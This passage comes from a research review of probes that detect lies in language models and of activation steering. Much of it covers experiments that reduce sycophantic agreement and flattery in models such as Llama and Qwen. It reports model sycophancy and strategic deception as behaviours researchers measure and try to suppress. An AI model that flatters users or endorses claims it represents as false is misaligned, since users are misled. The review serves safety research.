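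The labels for sycophancy are even less reliable. Hopkins and colleagues included a "self-sycophancy" setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when the message is presented as its own. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for this setting, 46% were unstable. A model's answer can also change at random when a user adds an opinion, and the original labels counted such changes as sycophantic lies. A detector trained on these labels could learn to recognise agreement without learning anything about lying.

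Random label errors push AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain a value of 0.12. They also cannot easily explain the poor results on Cooney and colleagues' models, whose beliefs the researchers had checked.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for separate kinds of lie. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. These lies came from science and maths questions where the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The researchers paired each case with one in which the same user had a different opinion and the model kept its answer, so a probe could not detect the lie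 from the question or the user's biography.

Sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods before the model was trained as a chat assistant. Probes for four of the five types of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original model and 0.62 in the chat version. Surface cues in the data would not obviously produce this drop, which suggests that chat training itself separates sycophancy from other falsehoods.

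Ying and colleagues also show how the geometry of two probes is related to transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity can mislead, because it counts every coordinate equally even if activations hardly vary along some of them. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look like near-opposites. If the second coordinate never changes, though, they rank all activations in the same order. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

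similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. In the example, the corrected similarity is 1. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It can't forecast performance on an unknown kind of lie, however, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

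A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on a single type of lie fails to find the general ones. But a joint probe can succeed even if the lies have nothing in common. If fabrications shifted activations along (1, 0) and sycophantic lies along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) would detect both.

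A better test is to leave one kind of lie out of the training data. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth, using Llama. The average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset. The 0.850 rises to 0.915 if the denials of hazardous knowledge are excluded. These results are hard to explain unless different kinds of lie share some of the signal. They also fit Hollinsworth and colleagues' success with 28 sources, though Hopkins and colleagues gained nothing on new lies by combining datasets for their fine-tuned detectors.

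## Steering benchmarks that compare abstract and specific targets

A probe can detect a concept along a direction that doesn't affect behaviour, so steering has to be tested separately. Two benchmarks from 2026 compared steering towards broad targets, such as "show enthusiasm", with steering towards narrow ones, such as "use the word *hooray*". In both, steering worked worst on the narrowest targets, which suggests that abstract targets are not harder to steer in general.

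### Broad aims and required phrases

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with targets at three levels of specificity. In the personality domain, a broad target might be to express autonomy. The middle level specifies a manner of doing so, such as stressing self-directed choice, and the narrowest level requires a particular word or phrase, such as "self-authored". Each level has eight targets, and each target has 70 pairs of training answers. One answer in each pair matches the target and the other does the opposite, with as few differences in wording as possible.

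The researchers then steered three models on new questions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 4, 4 and 1 scores 2, although its ordinary average is 3. A method therefore can't score well by producing gibberish that expresses the target.

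The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B on personality and on reasoning patterns, a domain the researchers built separately. RePS trains the steering direction on the pairs of answers instead of computing it by subtracting averages.

| Target | No steering | Difference of means | RePS | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality: broad aim | 0.58 | 3.10 | 3.04 | 2.99 |
| Personality: manner | 1.01 | 3.10 | 3.48 | 3.21 |
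| Personality: required phrase | 0.06 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| Reasoning: broad aim | 1.04 | 2.04 | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Reasoning: manner | 0.94 | 1.64 | 1.90 | 3.52 |
| Reasoning: required phrase | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 3.17 |

Difference-of-means steering did about as well overall as prompting on the broad personality aims. Its answers expressed the target more strongly (3.16 against 2.57) but followed the instruction less well (3.28 against 3.83). Steering failed completely when the target was a required phrase, while prompting still scored above 3.

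One likely reason is that steering adds the same direction at every token. That suits an attitude, which can colour a whole answer, but a required phrase has to appear at one point and then stop. Still, RePS also adds a fixed direction and scored 2.12 on the personality phrases, so part of the problem lies in how difference of means finds its direction. (RePS scored below 1 on the same phrases in the other two models.)

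The near-zero scores also come from very weak steering. Xu and colleagues chose a strength for each target using five validation questions. For difference of means on personality, they chose strengths of 3 to 7 for the broad aims, but 1 for seven of the eight required phrases. Presumably no strength worked on the validation questions for those phrases, so the search returned the lowest. In the examples they discuss, stronger steering often damaged the text without producing the phrase.

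The reasoning results suggest that broad aims are not always easy to steer toward. One reasoning aim, drawing conclusions only from the stated premises, is as broad as expressing autonomy but concerns how the parts of an answer relate to one another. Difference of means scored only 2.04 on reasoning aims in Gemma and 1.50 in Llama 3.1 8B, where a prompt scored 3.43. Strategic deception is also relational, so it is probably closer to these aims than to a personality trait.

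### Formatting, tone and personas

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more targets on smaller models. Its data set, ASTEER, combines 150 concepts with 50 prompts and contains about 1.4 million steered answers. The 50 low-level concepts concern form, such as using emojis or writing in capitals. The mid-level concepts include sarcasm and explicit empathy, and the high-level ones include personas such as a lawyer or a motivational coach. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense).

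In Gemma 2 2B, difference-of-means steering succeeded in 12.2% of cases for low-level concepts, 29.7% for mid-level and 27.0% for high-level. Mid-level concepts had the highest success rate and low-level concepts the lowest in all three models, and also when steering used the weights of a linear probe instead.

These percentages look poor because they average over every strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths for difference of means. If steering a concept worked on every prompt at 12 of those strengths and failed at the other 33, its success rate would be 27%, even though an operator who knew the right strength could steer it every time. A low rate can mean that steering rarely works for a concept or that it works only within a narrow range of strengths. As the strength rises, success typically increases and then falls, and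 the best range differs widely between concepts.

Some of the low-level targets, such as answers with exactly three bullet points or exactly four sentences, were almost bound to fail, because a constant push in one direction gives the model no obvious way to count. Fan and colleagues kept them because they wanted to predict failures as well as successes.

### Why broad targets may look easier than they are

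An unsteered answer is more likely to be enthusiastic than to contain the word "hooray", because enthusiasm can take many forms. In SteerEval, Gemma scored 1.61 on the broad sentiment aims before any steering, and 0.00 on the required phrases. Steering with a difference of means raised the sentiment score to 2.92, a gain of only 1.31. The judge's concept ratings also matched human ratings less closely for broad aims, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.96 for phrases. ASTEER removes the difference in starting scores by excluding cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, but the remaining answers may still need only a small change to meet a broad target.

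The levels in ASTEER also do not correspond neatly to abstraction. Thirteen of the 50 high-level concepts are topics or other things to mention, such as machine learning, cooking or a named country, which are more like the Golden Gate Bridge than like deception. Opening with praise for the user's question, a surface form of flattery, counts as low-level.

Both benchmarks mainly vary how broad a target is. Their results suggest that breadth alone does not prevent steering, which removes one reason to expect steering to fail on deception. But neither includes deception or any other target that depends on whether the model believes what it writes. By contrast, a reader can recognise a lawyer's tone from the text alone. The models are also small (1.7 to 3 billion parameters in ASTEER and 7 to 9 billion in SteerEval), so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the far larger models where strategic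 deception is the main worry.

### Predicting success from the answer token

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes that steering works when a concept is already aligned with the model's output, which could explain steering's success if breadth does not. The paper's test for this alignment is called the Linear Accessibility Profile.

In its final step, a language model multiplies the last activation by a large matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Researchers can apply the same step to an earlier layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there, a technique known as the logit lens. Billa applies it to prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Japan is located in", and calculates for each layer

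*A* = (prompts where the correct token comes first) / (all prompts).

If the correct token comes first for 40 of 100 prompts, *A* is 0.4. Billa then trains a small network to adjust the activation before the output step and measures accuracy again. A large improvement suggests that the layer contains the answer in a form the output step can't use directly, though a flexible network may also learn some of the answers. The profile also includes how strongly small random changes at each layer affect the output, since steering an unstable layer has unpredictable effects.

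Billa uses the two accuracies to distinguish three regimes:

| Direct accuracy | Accuracy with the added network | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept, so no steering method works there |
| Low | High | Difference of means fails, but a non-linear method might work |
| High | High | Difference of means works |

Whether steering works can depend on the layer. Researchers often steer at a middle layer, but in Gemma 2 2B direct accuracy at that layer was zero for all five kinds of factual question. When Billa tried to replace London with Paris, steering at the middle layer changed nothing, but steering at a later layer led the model to complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

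To compare concepts, Billa wrote sets of prompts that each have two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia for "continent" and even or odd for "parity". Across up to 24 sets and five models, the highest value of *A* at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase in the target token's probability. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the concepts in the same order. Steering worked most clearly for continent, where it raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it barely affected parity.

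Parity is also an exception to the rule in one model, Gemma 2 2B. Its accuracy was 0.265, higher than the 0.210 for "solid or liquid", but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006, compared with 0.146 for "solid or liquid". The target token for parity, "odd", ranked below 13,000th among the tokens that the parity direction promoted, while the target token for continent ranked third for its direction.

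Part of the high correlation comes from concepts that score almost zero on both measures. Among concepts with *A* above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. When Billa compared five less uniform groups of tasks, including arithmetic, geography and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The test may therefore work only when the concepts come in closely matched formats, and deception and its everyday alternatives do not.

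The list of concepts offers some evidence about another meaning of "abstract", which is that something can't be perceived by the senses. In Gemma, "round or flat" and "heavy or light" had accuracies of 0.006 and steering hardly affected them, while continent, which nobody can see or touch in the same way, steered well. The wording of the prompts may explain this, but these results are no evidence that perceptible qualities are easier to steer.

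Billa's test can't be applied directly to deception, because deception has no single answer token whose rank could show whether a layer represents it. Billa suggests extending the method by averaging over several tokens or by adding up the probabilities of every token that fits the concept. The second option could suit refusals, which often begin with stock phrases, but it is less suited to deception because a good lie looks like an ordinary answer.

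The only behavioural demonstration tested refusal in a model with 1 billion parameters. It used a different measure, how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at each layer. Over eight layers, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the effect of steering. Separation predicted the effect of steering less reliably in the factual tasks, where a trained linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

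### Variation between inputs

A high average can also hide many failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined 40 data sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, AI risk, truthfulness and sycophancy, using Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured how much the model preferred the option that showed the trait:

*m* = score of that option − score of the other option.

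They then steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting values of *m*. The slope of this line is the "steerability". If *m* rises from −1 at a strength of −1 to 3 at a strength of 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

In several data sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. The researchers had assigned the trait equally often to options A and B, and to "yes" and "no" where those were the choices, but steering still worked better towards some of these labels than others. In some data sets, this bias explained much of the variation between questions. Balancing the training data therefore does not guarantee that steering is independent of the answer format.

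Abstract traits were among both the easiest and the hardest to steer. Steering worked comparatively well on a data set about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. It worked badly on one about preferring immediate rewards, where the questions fell into two clusters. The two models were steerable on similar data sets, so how well steering worked depended more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. Directions that worked well on the original prompts also tended to work after the researchers added instructions for or against the trait, though usually less well.

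Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may be unsteerable because the model does not represent them linearly, or because it treats what people call one behaviour as several. Angelou and Smith raised the second possibility about deception.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for signs of unreliable steering in the training examples, using 36 such data sets and the same Llama model. The first sign is disagreement between examples. Each pair of answers gives a difference in activations, and the steering direction is the average of those differences. If two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), but the similarity is only about 0.32, so the average represents neither pair well. Higher agreement predicted more reliable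 steering.

Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the steering direction. Changing the type of prompt used to collect the activations produced noticeably different directions, but these worked about equally well, and none of the seven prompt types made steering reliable.

Unlike Billa's test, these checks don't require an answer token, so a researcher could run them on pairs of deceptive and honest answers. They would show whether the pairs differ in a consistent way, but not whether that difference reflects deception or something else, such as an instruction to lie.

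Fan and colleagues compare steered and unsteered activations over the first few tokens of an answer and use the differences to predict whether the full answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. On concepts left out of training, their predictor scored about 0.7, where 1 would mean no mistakes on any of the three outcomes. It identified over-steering most reliably and often misclassified successful steering as under-steering. Such a predictor could save time in choosing a steering strength, but training one for deception would require thousands of answers with trustworthy labels for whether the steering had worked.

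### Steering compared with prompting

Even if steering changes behaviour reliably, prompting or fine-tuning may work better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two Gemma models, using 500 target concepts for each layer tested. As in SteerEval, the overall score was the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings of how well each response expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Each rating here ran from 0 to 2.

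Prompting ranked first at steering and fine-tuning second. Of the other methods, only ReFT-r1, which the researchers had designed themselves, was competitive with these two. It trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple difference of means at both steering and detecting whether a text contained the concept. Methods that read activations, such as difference of means, were best at detection.

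Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, many of which are very narrow. Fan and colleagues did not reuse the list for this reason, and gave "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" as an example. Xu and colleagues argue that this narrowness helps explain why prompting beats steering on AxBench. In their own tests, steering came close to prompting on average when the aims were broad, and fell further behind as the targets became narrower.

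Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the original comparison underrated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. They matched features to the tags that users gave Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the strength for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, the features then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, in several of the forums. Prompting stayed ahead, but it also improved, which suggests that the new targets were easier as well.

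This supports the suspicion that labels, rather than features, caused some of the failures in DeLeeuw and colleagues' deception experiments. The remedy is harder to apply there, though, because labels for a model's lies are much harder to trust than the topic tags people can add to their own posts about baseball.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) also revises prompting's first-place ranking. Its steering method, which imitates the changes a prompt makes to a model's activations, outscored prompting at one layer in each of the two Gemma models. It scored higher because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

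Jørgensen and Hansen note that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. Losing to a prompt would also matter less for deception than it does for baseball, because an instruction to be honest works only if the model follows it, and safety researchers worry about models that won't.

A more serious problem for safety uses is how much these scores allow steering to damage the answers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested 50 AxBench concepts while also requiring answers to reach a minimum rating for fluency and for following the instruction. With a minimum of 1 out of 2, all 50 concepts passed for every method. Above 1.2, the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most, and at 1.7 no concept passed for every method.

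*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that those two ratings are also AxBench's only measures of side effects. A direction meant to reduce sycophancy could therefore score well even if it made a model contradict users who are right.

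## Steering experiments on sycophancy

Researchers have used steering to reduce sycophancy since 2023, but a drop in agreement with users does not show that the steering direction represents sycophancy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They built their steering vector from multiple-choice questions, subtracting the model's mean activation at the letter of the other answer from its mean activation at the letter of the answer that matched the user's views. When a user suggested eating only dessert, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with the vector added, and explained why the diet was unhealthy with the vector subtracted.

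Their measurements were less striking than this example. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60. Steering changed sycophancy the least of the seven behaviours they tested, whereas the probability of the corrigible answer ranged from 0.45 to 0.83. Steering also affected free-text answers, but fine-tuning on the same sycophancy questions did not.

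Later studies report much larger effects. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 configurations, for example from 76.5% to 24.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The study suggests that steering suppresses deference to authority. But these figures would also fall if steering made the model disagree more in general, so it is important to check, as a control, how often the model still agrees with users who are right.

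### Agreement with both sides of a question

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether Llama 3 8B would agree with both sides of 25 topics. The topics covered matters of taste, debatable opinions, common misconceptions and established facts. In each conversation, the user asked the model to answer as a friend, stated one side and asked whether it agreed. Buchan ran 20 trials for each side and classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time.

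Seven topics qualified. The model agreed in every trial that cats are better pets than dogs, and in 95% of trials that dogs are better than cats. It was consistent about established facts, always agreeing that the Earth is round and never that it is flat.

Buchan computed the steering direction from a subset of the topics, as the average activation when the model disagreed minus the average when it agreed. The activations came from layer 8, just before the answer began. With this direction added at a strength of 2, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a starting level of 93.2%. Agreement with true statements fell by 14% from a starting level of 95.7%, so the model became less willing to affirm, for instance, that vaccines do not cause autism. (The 95.7% matches the average for five of the six facts. The model had affirmed the sixth, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at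 the same time, in only 55% of trials. Across the whole category the fall was 20%.)

A one-sided test would have missed this damage because it would have included only the false side of each factual question. The model agreed with those false statements less than 6% of the time before steering, and steering did not change that rate. Since agreement about cats and dogs collapsed, the intervention would have looked precise. One-sided tests can also make a model seem sycophantic when it isn't. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but only 16% of the time that films are better than books.

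If the direction represented only deference to the user, steering should not have changed agreement with true statements. If steering had pushed the model uniformly towards "no", it should have lowered both kinds of agreement by similar amounts, since they started at similar levels. Buchan concludes that the direction represents agreement in general, and that steering reduces some agreement more easily than other agreement. The lower of the model's two agreement rates on a topic predicted the effect of steering well, with a correlation of 0.88 across the original topics and 0.84 across 12 new ones. This rate was 95% for cats and dogs and 16% for books and films. Zoos were an exception. The model usually agreed both that they are ethical and that they are not, but steering had only a third of the predicted effect.

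Buchan also compared how the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement. For each kind, Buchan found the ten directions along which the activations varied most, then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations. Yet the two sets captured almost equal shares of the steering direction, 31% and 33% of its squared length. The activations therefore distinguish the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction can't target one without the other. Some of the separation may reflect subject matter, because one group was mostly about topics like pets and drinks and the other about science and history, whereas random divisions mix these topics.

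The side effects also depended on the prompt. Buchan repeated part of the test at half the strength, replacing the friendly chat with a neutral question. Sycophantic agreement fell to 5% even without steering, but steering with the same direction cut agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with only to 97% in the friendly chat. An operator who measured side effects in one setting could badly underestimate them in another.

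### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) obtained a more encouraging result in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by separating the two kinds of agreement before computing any direction. In their main example, a user states a belief about 18 − 12 and the model gives its own answer.

| User's claim | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
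| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

A response also counts as sycophantic praise if the model adds "You are brilliant", regardless of its answer. The researchers introduced the user as a professor so that such praise for simple subtraction could not be sincere.

Nine data sets of this kind were built from arithmetic and simple facts, using only questions that the model could reliably answer correctly. Under a neutral prompt, the model had to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and assign it a much higher probability than any alternative. Without this filter, a model that agreed only because it lacked the right answer would have counted as sycophantic.

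For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between responses that showed it and all other responses, using activations from the end of the response. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2. Four other models showed the same pattern.

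They then steered three models with each direction. The table gives the average change in percentage points across layers, including early layers where steering had little effect.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
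| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |

These results have good specificity, but for sycophantic agreement they show only that steering can create the behaviour, because the filter had left almost none to remove. To test removal, Vennemeyer and colleagues used 2,451 harder questions without the filter. Qwen3-30B agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time, and subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered this only to 45.3%. Agreement with true claims fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, but it was already so low that steering could not have reduced it much. This floor hides side effects, as it does in a one-sided test.

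In another test, a simulated user pressed a false belief over several turns. Adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, 13 times the effect of adding the genuine direction. It also increased the number of times the model changed its position, but by only 1.4 times as much as the genuine direction did.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in layer and model probably don't fully explain why Buchan's steering had side effects while Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering was selective. Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two agreement directions separate only in later layers. But the side effects persisted when Buchan steered at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect on the answers. The models were also similar, since Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B selectively, and it is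 closely related to Buchan's Llama 3 8B.

The contrast set probably matters more. Suppose that late activations had two coordinates, one for agreeing with the user and one for giving a correct answer, each either 0 or 1. Sycophantic agreement would be (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). If all four were equally common, the method of Vennemeyer and colleagues would give these directions:

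sycophantic agreement: (1, 0) − (⅓, ⅔) = (⅔, −⅔)

genuine agreement: (1, 1) − (⅓, ⅓) = (⅔, ⅔)

The two directions are perpendicular. In an early layer that represented only agreement, both would be (⅔, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. Buchan's method groups both kinds of agreement together, so it would give the direction (1, 0), or its reverse for steering towards disagreement. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the two perpendicular directions, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

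This toy model reproduces the main geometric findings of both studies without any dedicated representation of sycophancy. It could also explain the selective steering. Adding (⅔, −⅔) favours both agreement and error. These lead to the same answer when the user is wrong but to different answers when the user is right, so their effects may then cancel out. Vennemeyer and colleagues took their activations after the model had written its answer, when a correctness signal would be easy to detect. Neither study tested this explanation, and Ying and colleagues' earlier result counts against it, since their probes for ordinary falsehoods barely detected sycophantic lies. Any correctness signal may therefore be specific to the kind of question.

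The two studies also measured different behaviours. The topics on which Buchan found sycophancy were nearly all matters of taste, and Llama 3 8B rarely endorsed a false statement about an established fact. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the model knew. Correctness can help separate good from bad agreement in arithmetic, but not on matters of taste such as cats versus dogs. A better comparison would apply Buchan's two-sided test to the separate directions in a model that often agrees with both true and false claims.

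### Whether the effect belongs to the named trait

Steering can reduce sycophancy even when the direction used is only weakly related to it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used directions for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from an existing library. The library's creators had computed these from a model playing each role, without using sycophancy labels, though the researchers did tune the steering strength on sycophancy questions. All were nearly perpendicular to a direction built specifically for sycophancy, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17.

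On philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion, steering towards the three roles reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as the purpose-built direction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen3 32B. Random directions also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, so part of the effect there may come from any disturbance to the model. In a small check, Qwen steered with the skeptic and judge directions still gave the correct fact in response to all eight true and all eight false claims, so these directions did not make it contradict everyone. Steering towards agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy, so the role names were only a partial guide to the effects.

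Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested more systematically whether an effect is specific to one direction in *STEERCHECK*. They compared a difference-of-means sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B with 960 alternatives. Directions can differ in how much they disrupt a model at the same strength, so they adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

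The original direction shifted the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on a log-probability scale. The 320 random directions averaged 1.12, and none exceeded the original's effect. Reversing the original direction reversed its effect, so the direction clearly mattered. But alternative directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it achieved 73% of its effect. Steering can therefore work much better than chance without showing that one direction is the model's representation of sycophancy.

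In a stricter comparison, Luo and colleagues randomly swapped the "sycophantic" and "honest" labels within training pairs and recomputed the direction 320 times. Four of these directions beat the original, and the original failed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. All four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the original, so the comparison partly tested the original against near-copies of itself. This can happen when training pairs differ mostly along one axis, because even random labels then often produce a direction close to that axis.

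Luo and colleagues' most informative test presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model's preferences in two ways. Steering improved the scores for all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but worsened them for three of the four when the user was right. Luo and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a general tendency to oppose the user. The training pairs may have encouraged this tendency, because one side of each pair always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

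In freely written answers rated by three people, steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. It hardly changed Qwen's answers. DeepSeek had failed on both preference scores and Qwen had passed on one, so the same direction can pass or fail depending on whether researchers measure preferences between fixed options or read what the model writes.

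### Finer divisions of sycophancy

Two studies from July 2026 divide sycophantic agreement further. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, where a model abandons a correction after the user objects, from opinion sycophancy, where it abandons a neutral position. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering directions for the two types had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other type as on its own.

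Whether factual and opinion sycophancy are one concept or two seems to depend on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between their directions was −0.11. Steering with the factual direction could change the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, but the opinion direction could change it by only 11. The opinion direction could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, and the factual direction could change it by 19.

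In Llama, using both directions at separate strengths reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single direction computed from both kinds of example. The figures for factual sycophancy were 9% and 11%. Some of the improvement may come from having a second strength to tune. None of the factual examples included a user who was right, so the experiment could not show whether the model had become more contrary.

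*Gotta Catch them all* divides sycophancy by apparent motive into warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Its experiments put Gemma 2 9B in 948 social situations, with a persona prompt for each motive. A linear probe identified the motive perfectly from activations from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that judged only the text was right 57.8% of the time. The probe still reached 96.7% when only the situation suggested a motive, which suggests it was not just detecting the persona prompt. *Gotta Catch them all* acknowledges that the wording of the situations may explain this result.

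Adding eight directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift, compared with 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. The directions can evidently induce these behaviours, but the model can also produce them in other ways. The study did not test whether steering could turn one motive into another. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), an earlier proposal by the same researchers, found that the sycophancy direction in small models aligned most closely with extraversion, possibly because the examples mixed sycophancy with enthusiasm.

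Finer divisions leave fewer examples for each direction, which makes false discoveries more likely. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, a difference of means separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.81, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. With 1,536 coordinates and so few examples, the method could find a difference between almost any two groups.

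More data did not help much. The best AUROC on new questions was 0.58 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B, although the same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had objected. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided in advance to attempt an intervention only if the AUROC reached 0.70. Their models are tiny by current standards, and they looked only at the activation just before the reply, so a usable direction may exist elsewhere. But their results are a good reason to distrust directions that researchers have tested only on the examples used to find them.

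The two models also differed in which kind of pressure affected them more. A plain "Are you sure?" made Qwen switch to a wrong answer in 49.7% of cases, compared with 37.7% when the user sounded upset. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. The same division of sycophancy into types may therefore not suit both models.

### Whether splitting the trait rescues steering

Baez and colleagues could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly inside Gemma 3, but steering with either direction had much the same effect. So detecting a distinction inside a model does not guarantee that it is useful for steering. A better standard is whether steering one kind of sycophancy leaves the other unchanged.

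By that standard, the division between agreement and praise has the best support. It held in three models, with only modest side effects even where praise steering was strongest. The division between sycophantic and genuine agreement also held in all three, but mainly on simple questions and when the researchers added sycophancy. The division between facts and opinions held in one of two models, and the division by motive has not been tested this way.

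Splitting sycophancy into narrower behaviours can therefore make steering useful for controlling them, but it also suggests that sycophancy was the wrong target for a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that a broad direction can still work because an average over several behaviours overlaps with each of them. However, steering with it may also suppress agreement that users should get. A developer who uses a narrower direction to remove flattery can't assume that the model will also stop endorsing false claims.

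The distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement is the most useful one, but it may also be the hardest to extend to other cases. If the two separate because the model represents the user's answer as wrong, steering could help when a user gets a sum wrong. It would help much less when a user asks whether a business plan is promising or a poem is good, since the model may have no settled answer to contradict. Researchers would then be able to isolate only the endorsement of claims the model represents as false, which is closer to dishonesty than to flattery.

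## Steering experiments on deception and honesty

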